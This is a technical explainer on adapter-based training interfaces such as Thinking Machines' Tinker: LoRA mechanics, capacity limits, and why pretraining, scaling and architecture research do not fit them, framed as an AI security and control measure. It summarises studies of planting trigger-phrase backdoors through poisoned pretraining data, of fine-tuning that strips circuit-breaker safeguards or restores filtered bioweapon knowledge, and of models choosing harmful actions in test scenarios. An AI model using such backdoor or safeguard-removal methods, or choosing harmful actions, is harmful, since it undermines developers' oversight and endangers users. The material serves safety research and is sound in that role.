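# Research that adapter-based training interfaces cannot carry

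## What an adapter-based training interface allows and fixes

An adapter-based training interface is a remote service that trains a small add-on to a large AI model while the model itself stays on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines, an AI company, launched one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends Tinker text, a measure of error and a few settings. Tinker's servers do the heavy computation and send back numbers and generated text. The researcher can change how the model behaves without needing the model's file.

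That separation matters for AI security because whoever copies a model's file can run the model anywhere. If researchers inside an AI company could work through a service of this kind, the company could give far fewer people and AI agents direct access to its most capable models. But researchers who want to redesign a model, try a new training rule, look at the model's inner workings or compress it need operations that the service does not offer.

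### Weights, gradients and a training step

A neural network's weights are its learned numbers, most of which sit in large tables called matrices. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own integer. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes that list through many layers, which multiply it by their weight matrices. The intermediate numbers are called activations. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of that probability, the log-probability, which is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones.

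Training changes the weights so that these probabilities improve. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the computer runs some text through the model and calculates a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the correct token. It is about 1.39 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if a given weight increased slightly. Finally, an optimizer uses the gradients to change the weights. The simplest optimizer multiplies each weight's gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.48.

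Developers first pretrain a model by starting from random weights and repeating this step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on much less data, and full fine-tuning changes every weight.

### The adapter

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives the formula as

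W' = W + BA

where W' is the matrix that the model actually uses. If W has n rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and Tinker's default is 32. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, writes the same formula with a scaling constant in front of BA, which does not affect the counting.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 32, the adapter matrices B and A hold 4096 × 32 = 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together, one sixty-fourth as many as the original matrix.

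The saving also limits what the change can be. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. The adapter measures how far the layer's input points in the direction of A, and adds that multiple of B to the layer's output. A rank-32 adapter does this with 32 such pairs. The product BA still has 4096 rows and columns, but it can alter the output along only 32 directions, whereas full fine-tuning could alter it along all 4096.

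The same restriction shows up in the gradients. Full fine-tuning would use a 4096 by 4096 matrix of gradients, G. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, both of which are thin matrices. The computer never has to build G in full, since it can pass the activations through A first and work with 32 numbers per token. W is used in every calculation but never changes, so one copy can serve many people at once, each with their own A and B. Thinking Machines said it chose LoRA because this lets several training runs share the same pool of computers, which lowers the cost.

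Adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small datasets but trail it on large ones, according to Thinking Machines.

### One training step on Tinker

Earlier hosted services, such as OpenAI's, ran the provider's training algorithm on the customer's data. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that Tinker instead breaks training into low-level operations, and the customer writes the algorithm that combines them. Below, a "call" means one of these operations.

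A caller starts by naming a frozen base model, and the server creates an adapter for it. The caller then uses `forward_backward` to send a batch of examples and name a loss, such as cross-entropy. Each example contains input tokens, target tokens and whatever else the loss requires. The sample code in Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference page for the training calls, trains a model to follow "Hello" with "world". The server runs the forward and backward passes through the base model and the adapter, and adds the gradients to a running total, so a caller who wants a larger batch can send several `forward_backward` calls.

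The `optim_step` call applies the update. Its only input is a handful of settings for Adam, the most widely used optimizer, and Tinker's version is identical to the AdamW routine in the programming library PyTorch except that its weight decay starts at zero. For each number θ in A and B, with gradient g, AdamW keeps two running averages:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

After a correction for the averages' start at zero, it computes

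θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · θ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every number gently towards zero. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.AdamParams* lists six settings a caller can send: η, β₁, β₂, ε, λ and a limit on the overall size of the gradient.

`forward_backward` and `optim_step` each return a placeholder immediately, so a program can send `optim_step` before the result of `forward_backward` arrives. This avoids some network delay. To see what the adapter has learned, the caller requests text samples, which the server generates from the adapted model.

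| Call | What the caller sends | What the server does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forward` | Tokens and the name of a loss | Runs the model without computing gradients | Log-probabilities and the loss |
| `forward_backward` | Tokens and the name of a loss | Runs the model both ways and accumulates the adapter's gradients | Log-probabilities and the loss |
| `forward_backward_custom` | Tokens and a loss function that the caller wrote | The same, with the caller's loss | The loss and any statistics the caller defined |
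| `optim_step` | Up to six Adam settings | Updates A and B | A confirmation |
| `sample` | A prompt and sampling settings | Generates text with the adapted model | Tokens |
| `save_state` | A name for the checkpoint | Stores the training state | A path for loading it later |

The custom loss gives callers most of their freedom, and it also marks a boundary. The caller's function receives the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens, and it can combine them in any way that has a gradient. For each number θ in the adapter, the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

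∂L/∂θ = Σₜ (∂L/∂ℓₜ) · (∂ℓₜ/∂θ)

where L is the loss and ℓₜ the log-probability of token t. The caller's function determines the first factor. The second depends on the model's insides, and only the server can compute it. Any loss that depends on the model solely through log-probabilities therefore works. That takes in preference training, which compares the log-probabilities of a better and a worse answer. It also takes in reinforcement learning, in which the caller samples answers, scores them on their own machine and raises the log-probability of those that scored well. A loss that penalises some pattern in the activations does not work, because the function never receives them.

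Callers can also download the trained adapter and use it elsewhere, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* overview. The adapter is of little use on its own, since A and B only describe a change to W. But B has as many rows as W, so its shape reveals the size of every matrix it attaches to. This reveals nothing new for Tinker, because its base models are open-weight and anyone can download them. A company with an unpublished architecture would probably want to keep the adapters on its servers as well.

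### What the caller cannot touch

Most obviously, a caller cannot read or directly edit the base weights W. No call returns any part of W, and `optim_step` updates only the adapter, so the caller cannot, for example, set some entries of W to zero.

The choice of base model fixes the architecture. A caller picks the model by name and can choose the adapter's rank, but cannot add a layer, replace the attention mechanism or change how the model routes tokens between its parts.

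Changing the settings does not change the optimizer's form. The documentation is slightly inconsistent about whether `forward_backward` returns gradients. The reference page lists them among its outputs, but the overview describes the server as accumulating them, and the sample code reads only losses and statistics. Either way, none of the documented training calls accepts a gradient or a finished update from the caller, so someone who computed a better update on their own machine could not submit it. `load_state` does not help either, because it takes the path of a checkpoint that Tinker has already saved.

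No training call has an argument for numerical precision, the number of bits the server uses to store and multiply each number. Callers also cannot read or replace activations. The custom-loss call has an argument for the kind of input the loss function receives, but Thinking Machines currently supports only "logprobs". This argument would be a natural place to add other kinds of input.

These limits have held for a year. The diagram in Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (15 October 2026) shows four functions, `sample`, `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `save_state`, and Redwood Research described the same core a week after the launch. The Thinking Machines overview still describes the service as LoRA, "not full fine-tuning". The company has instead expanded its choice of base models by more than 20, from 14 that were all text-only. The models now range from 4 billion to 1 trillion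 parameters, and most accept images. Customers have gained audit logs and finer control over project access. The service now runs on low-level GPU code written specially for LoRA, which speeds up adapters but doesn't help callers who need a different operation. Thinking Machines' *What's new* page adds the company's own Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active at a time.

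### Why AI companies might adopt such interfaces

Tinker's base models are public, so it protects no secrets, but a company could copy its design for internal use with a model that it does want to protect. Redwood Research's "informed guess" is that 90% of the researchers at frontier AI developers whose work involves fine-tuning do it with scripts that run on machines with access to the weights. A script that can load the weights can also save a copy of them, or run the model where nobody logs the output. An interface removes both possibilities for ordinary users and leaves the company with fewer servers to defend. The same argument applies to AI agents that do research, which companies may trust less than their staff. It doesn't depend on the exact figure of 90%, which is one author's impression and not a survey result. Redwood discloses in its post that it had early access to Tinker in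 exchange for bug reports.

The post acknowledges two remaining risks. An attacker could target the servers themselves, and a user could train harmful behaviour into an adapter without monitoring catching it. The author considers it unclear whether anyone can reliably prevent or detect the second. The effect on speed is also uncertain. Sending each call over a network takes time, but the server can save time by batching many users' work together, and the author leaves open which effect is larger. The author expects researchers to accept the arrangement because they were glad to let central servers run models for them, and because Tinker, unlike earlier training services, is flexible enough that they might choose it even when they could have the weights.

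### Three questions for an experiment

Whether an experiment fits such an interface, and whether it matters if it does not, comes down to three questions.

1. Can the available calls express the experiment?
2. If they can, would the result hold for a model trained without an adapter?
3. If they cannot, does the experiment need protected weights, or would a proxy model do?

Protected weights are the weights of a model so capable that its developer wants as few people and programs as possible to access them. A proxy model used in its place can be a small model, a public one, or an early checkpoint of a large model from before it became very capable.

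A study of how a new reward changes a model's personality easily passes the first question, since it needs only sampling, a loss and updates. The second question is needed because an experiment can run without errors and still mislead. For example, a researcher might measure how quickly a model learns a very large collection of documents. Every call will succeed, but the adapter may be too small for the material, in which case learning would be slow more because of the adapter than the model.

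Experiments that fail the first question differ a great deal in how much they weaken a company's security. Redwood Research lists new optimizers and pretraining research as work that can be done on small models, and most performance engineering as work that can be done on early checkpoints. Researchers in these areas need full access to some model, but not to a dangerous one. Redwood names the study of a model's internals as the main kind of work that needs detailed access to the weights of frontier models. It lists research on quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, only as a "maybe" for proxy models, because researchers may have to test it on the model that the company is about to deploy.

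## Full fine-tuning, pretraining and scaling experiments

A service like Tinker doesn't support full fine-tuning or pretraining, because its callers can only attach an adapter to a finished model. It therefore can't support scaling experiments either, which repeat pretraining at several model sizes to predict how a larger model would turn out. An adapter can often do the same job as full fine-tuning, but it can't replace pretraining, which several recent safety studies depend on.

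### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter stores everything it learns in the matrices A and B, which have a limited number of parameters (learned numbers). Schulman estimates their capacity in bits. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter if trained long enough. Language models usually have a loss of around 1 bit per token on their training data, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of one half. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it, so a million tokens need at most about a million bits, or half a million parameters. A model that learns general patterns without memorising the text needs less, but Schulman leaves open how much.

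Thinking Machines gives Tinker users a more cautious rule of thumb for supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. The adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training data has output tokens. The company calls this a very rough approximation.

Schulman counts 0.70 billion parameters in a rank-256 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. That is about 2.7 million parameters per unit of rank, so an adapter at Tinker's default rank of 32 has about 88 million. Under the rule, it can absorb about 88 million tokens, or 100,000 answers of nearly 900 tokens each.

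Rank also limits each training step. If a step changes B by a small amount dB and A by dA, the adapted matrix W' changes by dB·A + B·dA. Each of these terms has rank r at most. *LoRA-Pro* (2024) concludes that a step of adapter training equals a step of full fine-tuning with a gradient of rank 2r at most. With the simplest optimizer and the adapter gradients given earlier, the step is

ΔW' = −η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

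With the same learning rate η, full fine-tuning would apply −ηG, where G is the full gradient. The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies along the adapter's r input directions, and BBᵀ keeps only the part along its r output directions. B starts at zero, so only the GAᵀA term has any effect on the first step.

### Where adapters match full fine-tuning

Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) tested when these limits matter in practice. It compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The supervised runs made one pass through Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. The study tuned the learning rate separately for every combination. The best rate for adapters was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, so a researcher who reuses the full fine-tuning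 rate may wrongly conclude that adapters work badly.

High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning produced nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, later at higher ranks. They kept improving after that, but gained less per step.

On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the adapters' disadvantage also grew with batch size, the number of examples that contribute to one update. A higher rank did not reduce this disadvantage. Schulman suggests this is probably because a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the disadvantage may not matter to someone who only wants a good model, but it would matter to a researcher studying large-batch training.

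Adapters on the attention matrices alone did much worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Extra rank did not make up for this. An attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 0.24 billion.

In Schulman's reinforcement learning experiments, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. He trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder set, rewarding correct answers. Such a small adapter was enough because an attempt that ends in a single reward gives the model roughly 1 bit of information, however long the answer is. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Schulman predicts that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning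 model that learned from 5.3 million attempts. The 1-bit estimate applies to policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. A method that also trained the model to predict its surroundings could learn far more from each attempt.

Other groups have since obtained similar results in reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's guide to Schulman's post reports that a rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning over 500 steps. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains models on their own reflections about earlier attempts, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also cites an earlier study in which adapters matched or slightly beat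 full fine-tuning when LLaMA-7B was trained on human feedback.

The evidence on supervised training is more mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on a classifier that detects unsafe prompts, using 15 random seeds for each. The main test was inconclusive. After the researchers retuned the learning rates on separate data, the adapters scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which met the study's criterion for equivalence. Retuning raised the adapters' score by 1.88 points and cut the spread between their seeds to a third, but lowered full fine-tuning's score by 0.56 points.

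The clearest contradiction comes from *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to guide customers through branching procedures. Another AI model played the customer and graded the results from 1 to 5. On a travel-booking procedure with 14 steps and 1,912 training conversations, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 4.11 for correctly carrying out the procedure with full fine-tuning, and between 2.10 and 2.54 with adapters of rank 16 to 128. On an insurance procedure with 55 steps, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.47 with full fine-tuning and 2.10 with a rank-128 adapter. The gap was much smaller for technical support, at 4.50 against 4.14. Using a different AI grader reduced the differences but did not change the order.

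The rule of thumb would not have predicted these failures. Even if each travel conversation ran to 2,000 tokens, the dataset would have fewer than 4 million tokens, and the smallest adapter had 13 million parameters. Dennis and colleagues argue that the task needs a high-rank change. They measured how full fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix and found that the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43 to 51% of the change, measured by the sum of its squared entries. But this describes only the solution that full fine-tuning found, so a low-rank solution that behaves as well could still exist.

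The learning rate is a possible weakness in the study. Dennis and colleagues used one learning rate for all the adapters, ten times that of full fine-tuning, as Schulman recommends. But Schulman divides the adapter's output by its rank so that one learning rate suits every rank. Dennis and colleagues instead multiplied the output by 2 at every rank, so the first update at rank 128 is about eight times as large as at rank 16. This could explain why their scores fell as the rank rose. Dennis and colleagues reply that a different rate would not have helped, because the adapter's loss on unseen conversations had reached its minimum by the third pass through the data. That isn't conclusive, since the loss can also reach its minimum early when the learning rate is too high.

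However that dispute is resolved, it matters that their rank-32 adapter had a lower loss on unseen conversations than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure much worse. Schulman's supervised experiments measured only loss, so they show that adapters predict text as well as full fine-tuning does, but not that the resulting models behave equally well.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, measured capacity more directly by training adapters on invented phone books and on false facts such as "Paris is in Italy", then testing recall. Recall improved with rank and fell as the number of facts grew, and low-rank adapters failed earliest. The largest collection had only 20,000 tokens, while even a rank-2 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has over 5 million parameters. The rule of thumb is therefore a poor guide to exact recall.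 Splitting a larger phone book among several small adapters worked better than using one big adapter with the same total number of parameters, but only when the system always picked the right adapter. A user of a training interface could try this, since each adapter is a separate training run.

### Pretraining and scaling experiments

Pretraining uses far more text than any of these experiments. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announces the company's first open model, which has 975 billion parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A rank-32 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 88 million parameters, so training it on that much data would mean about 500,000 tokens per parameter. An adapter on Inkling itself would have about 15 billion parameters, and 3,000 tokens for each, if it were one sixty-fourth the size of the model, the proportion for a rank-32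 adapter on a 4096 × 4096 matrix.

Inkling as a whole also breaks the rule, with 46 pretraining tokens per parameter. Pretraining uses every weight to compress the data into general patterns rather than storing it word for word. The rule only indicates when an adapter is likely to keep up with full training, and an adapter trained on 45 trillion tokens would fall far short. Raising the rank does not solve this, because an adapter of rank 2048 for a 4096 × 4096 matrix already has as many parameters as the matrix and so no longer saves anything.

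Pretraining research is also hard to do with adapters because the frozen base model has already been pretrained, apart from any limit on adapter capacity. Researchers in this area study how pretraining shapes a model's weights, for example what happens if the training data omits a subject or introduces it late. A provider could offer random weights as a base model, but that wouldn't help much, because an adapter could change them in only a few directions.

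A scaling experiment needs many pretraining runs. The largest models cost too much for trial and error, so developers train a series of smaller ones from scratch, record the final loss of each and fit a curve to the results. A common choice is

L(N) = L₀ + c · N^(−k)

where N is the number of parameters, L₀ is the loss that an unlimited model would approach, and c and k come from the fit. If k were 0.3, a model ten times larger would halve its distance from L₀. Developers extend the curve to sizes they have not yet tried, and they compare curves to decide which architecture or dataset will be best at full size.

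Pretraining scaling experiments require the experimenter to choose each model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, but both are already fixed for every model the interface offers. Fitting a curve through those models would not work, because they differ in data and architecture as well as size. The interface does allow scaling experiments on fine-tuning, such as Schulman's comparison of adapter ranks, which a user could repeat with different amounts of data.

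Researchers also use scaling experiments to study security. An attacker who plants documents on the public web can hide a backdoor in a model trained on them, so that a trigger phrase sets off unwanted behaviour. Earlier work assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

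The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 of them were enough but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The finding depends on comparing models trained on very different amounts of clean text, which is impossible if researchers can only start from pretrained models.

Souly and colleagues also ran a similar test with fine-tuning, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's public service, on GPT-3.5-turbo. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. Researchers could run that test through a training interface, but on its own it could not have shown that the same holds for pretraining.

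### Safety studies that begin with pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about biological threats from the training data makes a model harder to misuse. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main stage and 50 billion in a final stage with more specialised data. One model trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a keyword list flagged possibly relevant documents. The strict filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main data and 9.36% of the final-stage data. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and removed 4.96% of that data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

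The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on biology texts. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within several hundred steps. Filtering did not reduce general abilities, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and no safeguard in the study withstood a combination of retraining and prompting.

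The comparison included circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains adapters to scramble the activations that harmful text produces and preserve the others. Before any retraining, it performed about as well as filtering, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model, even on harmless Wikipedia text. The knowledge was probably still in the frozen weights, and the adapters only blocked access to it. Circuit breaking would not run on Tinker because its loss depends on activations.

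Pretraining data also affects how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training on text about AI systems changes a model's behavior. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each of which took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

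The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the harmful one. The ordinary model chose it 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Training on stories of badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%, and training on stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On questions that no synthetic document had covered, the stories of well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on stories of well-behaved AI.

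These results call for some caution because a forced choice between two actions is much simpler than real conduct, the models were well behind the frontier, and the runs were too expensive to repeat with different seeds. The models trained with synthetic documents also scored 2 to 4 points lower on general benchmarks.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts safety labels and short reflections between segments of the original pretraining documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes other teams' attempts to remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, and cites evidence that safety measures make a model more robust when applied earlier in training. An adapter on a finished model cannot test such a claim about timing. The experiments with 6.9-billion-parameter models did not need protected weights, though, because the researchers used their own small models or public ones.

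### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on more raw text with the same objective used in pretraining. It is a borderline case because Tinker can run it, and the only doubt is whether the adapter has enough capacity.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in some experiments and about 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining in others. The adapters learned less but lost less of what the model already knew. Schulman, who otherwise defends adapters, cites this work as evidence that they underperform when training resembles pretraining. *SRPO* cites an earlier finding that adapters lagged by 13% after large-scale supervised training.

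The table applies Tinker's rule of thumb to the studies above, using the parameter count of Llama-3.1-8B, which is close in size to the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Matrices in a model of this size have a rank of at most 4,096, so an adapter's rank cannot exceed that.

| Training run | Tokens | Rank the rule calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to restore knowledge (O'Brien and colleagues) | About 150 million, read twice | 56 |
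| Late synthetic documents (Tice and colleagues) | 1 billion | About 370 |
| Mathematics or code (Frankle and colleagues) | 20 billion | About 7,300 |
| Filtered pretraining (O'Brien and colleagues) | 550 billion | About 200,000 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | 45 trillion | About 16 million |

The second row is the most interesting for safety research. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only at the end, in 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, half of them new and half repeated from earlier data. After the usual assistant training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout. A high-rank adapter might therefore capture most of the benefit, although Tice and colleagues trained all the weights and did not test one. The interface would also have to offer the model from before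 assistant training.

Researchers call the last stage before assistant training "midtraining", and several recent safety proposals use it. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) combines safety examples with general reasoning examples at this stage, on the grounds that it usually involves more data than later training and can teach new knowledge. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that midtraining helped under favourable conditions, but that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override it. The team could not afford to repeat its runs with many seeds. Adapters would reduce the computation only modestly, since Schulman estimates that a training pass with an adapter takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning.

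Resuming a pretraining run is harder to imitate. Souly and colleagues did this for some of their poisoning tests to avoid starting from scratch. They used Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point, using the intermediate weights and the optimizer's saved running averages for every weight. Tinker's `save_state` and `load_state` calls let a caller resume training an adapter in the same way, but not the base model.

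A provider could get around the limit on rank by merging a finished adapter into the base model and starting a new one on top, because the sum of many low-rank changes can have a high rank. None of the calls described earlier does this, and there is evidence that repeated merging damages a model.

### Equal scores, different weights

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weights of models that had reached similar scores by the two methods. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the existing parts, while adapters added strong new parts whose directions resembled none of the originals. The paper calls these new parts "intruder dimensions". In LLaMA2-7B, an older open model from Meta, they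 appeared in adapters up to at least rank 256 but were absent from a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics.

The new parts, called intruder dimensions, are linked to forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. In RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, the number of intruder dimensions had a correlation of 0.971 with forgetting, where 1 is perfect. To check whether intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, this undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original parts of similar strength made the forgetting worse.

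Whether a model forgets more with adapters or with full fine-tuning depends on how researchers use the adapters. After a single task, models usually forgot less with adapters, in line with the result of Frankle and colleagues, though a high learning rate could reverse this. After six successive tasks, with the adapter merged into the model each time, RoBERTa forgot more with adapters than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and each task had added its own intruder dimensions.

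These differences matter when a researcher uses an adapter to predict what full fine-tuning would do, but not when the adapter itself will be deployed, because the experiment then tests the model that people will use. Suppose a company wants to predict how quickly its safety training will wear off as it continues to train all of a model's weights. An adapter experiment could underestimate the loss after one round of training and overestimate it after several.

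A test of how well a model resists retraining could mislead in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge with both adapters and full fine-tuning. The rule of thumb gives a rank of about 56 for the texts they used. A tester who left Tinker's rank at 32 might give the attack too little capacity and conclude that the safeguard is stronger than it is.

Researchers can guard against some of these errors by running the same experiment both ways on a small open model. They cannot count the intruder dimensions in a protected model through the interface, because counting them means comparing the original weight matrices with the adapted ones. Weakening those dimensions as a remedy also requires access to the weights.

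## Architecture changes

A model's architecture is the sequence of operations that turns its input into its output, together with the sizes of the weight matrices those operations use. Developers choose it before training. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because training gave their weights different values.

Most language models are variants of the transformer, a design from 2017. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts read the residual stream, the running vector for each token, and add their result to it:

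xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the vector before step l, and F is the attention or feed-forward computation. Architecture researchers change F, how the steps connect, or how text becomes tokens.

### What an adapter can imitate

An adapter can only add a small side path next to an existing matrix. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.LoraConfig* lets callers set the rank, a random seed, and whether adapters go on each of the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the unembedding. The unembedding is the last matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for each possible token. According to Thinking Machines, merging a finished adapter into its base model produces an ordinary model that standard software can load. This works because the adapter doesn't change the architecture.

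An adapter can sometimes imitate a different architecture without gaining its benefits. In attention, each token has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the weight that token i gives to an earlier token j grows with qᵢ · kⱼ. An adapter can change the matrices that produce q and k, so it could make a model ignore most earlier tokens, much as sparse attention does. But the server would still compare each query with every earlier key, so this would save no computation.

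Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. An adapter can change which experts process a token by altering the activations that reach the router, but it can't change the number of experts or the rule that picks them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, changed that rule in its V4 models, where the first few layers now choose experts by applying a fixed formula to the token's integer ID.

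Adapters cannot make some other changes at all. In the equation above, xₗ passes to the next step without being multiplied by any matrix, so an adapter meant to change the connection between layers has nothing to attach to. An adapter cannot add a layer for the same reason. It also cannot add a row for a new token, because BA always has as many rows as W. At most, a caller can teach the model a new use for an existing token.

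### Two recent designs from DeepSeek

*mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) changes the connections between layers. It builds on hyper-connections, an earlier design that gives each token several parallel residual streams (four in the paper's experiments) and mixes them with a small learned matrix H at every step. Ignoring the layers' own contributions, a signal is multiplied by the H matrix of every step it crosses. If each step amplified it by 10%, 80 steps would amplify it about 2,000 times. In a 27-billion-parameter model using hyper-connections, the researchers measured peak amplification of about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped around training step 12,000.

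The remedy was to require every H to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and a product of such matrices also meets these conditions. The largest amplification fell to about 1.6. It stayed above the ideal value of 1 because the computer only approximates the constraint.

The team trained ordinary and modified models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At the largest size, the modified model's final loss was 0.021 lower. It scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary model, and 63.4 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, compared with 59.0. Unconstrained hyper-connections scored 48.9 and 63.0, so most of the improvement came from the extra streams, while the constraint mainly made training stable. The design added 6.7% to training time. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*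 (2026) argues that the constraint is too strict and limits what the connections can express.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the design at far larger scale, in one model with 284 billion parameters and another with 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active for any token. It also replaces the attention mechanism. A transformer normally stores a key and a value vector for every earlier token, and this KV cache becomes very large for long documents. Some of V4's layers compress each group of stored entries into one, then attend only to the most relevant compressed entries and a few recent uncompressed tokens. Other layers compress the entries much more and attend to all the compressed entries.

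DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Lower numerical precision accounts for some of the saving. V4 was also trained with a new optimizer, so its benchmark scores don't isolate the architecture's effect on its abilities.

### Why these experiments start from new weights

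A developer could add hyper-connections to a finished model by setting each H so that it initially changes nothing, and then continue training. That would test whether an old network can learn to use the new connections, but not whether a network trained with them from the start is better, which a company planning its next model needs to know. Xie and colleagues therefore pretrained every model they compared.

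The parts of a design also affect one another. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation each of several improvements saved in a small transformer. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older kind of network, but combining the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T.

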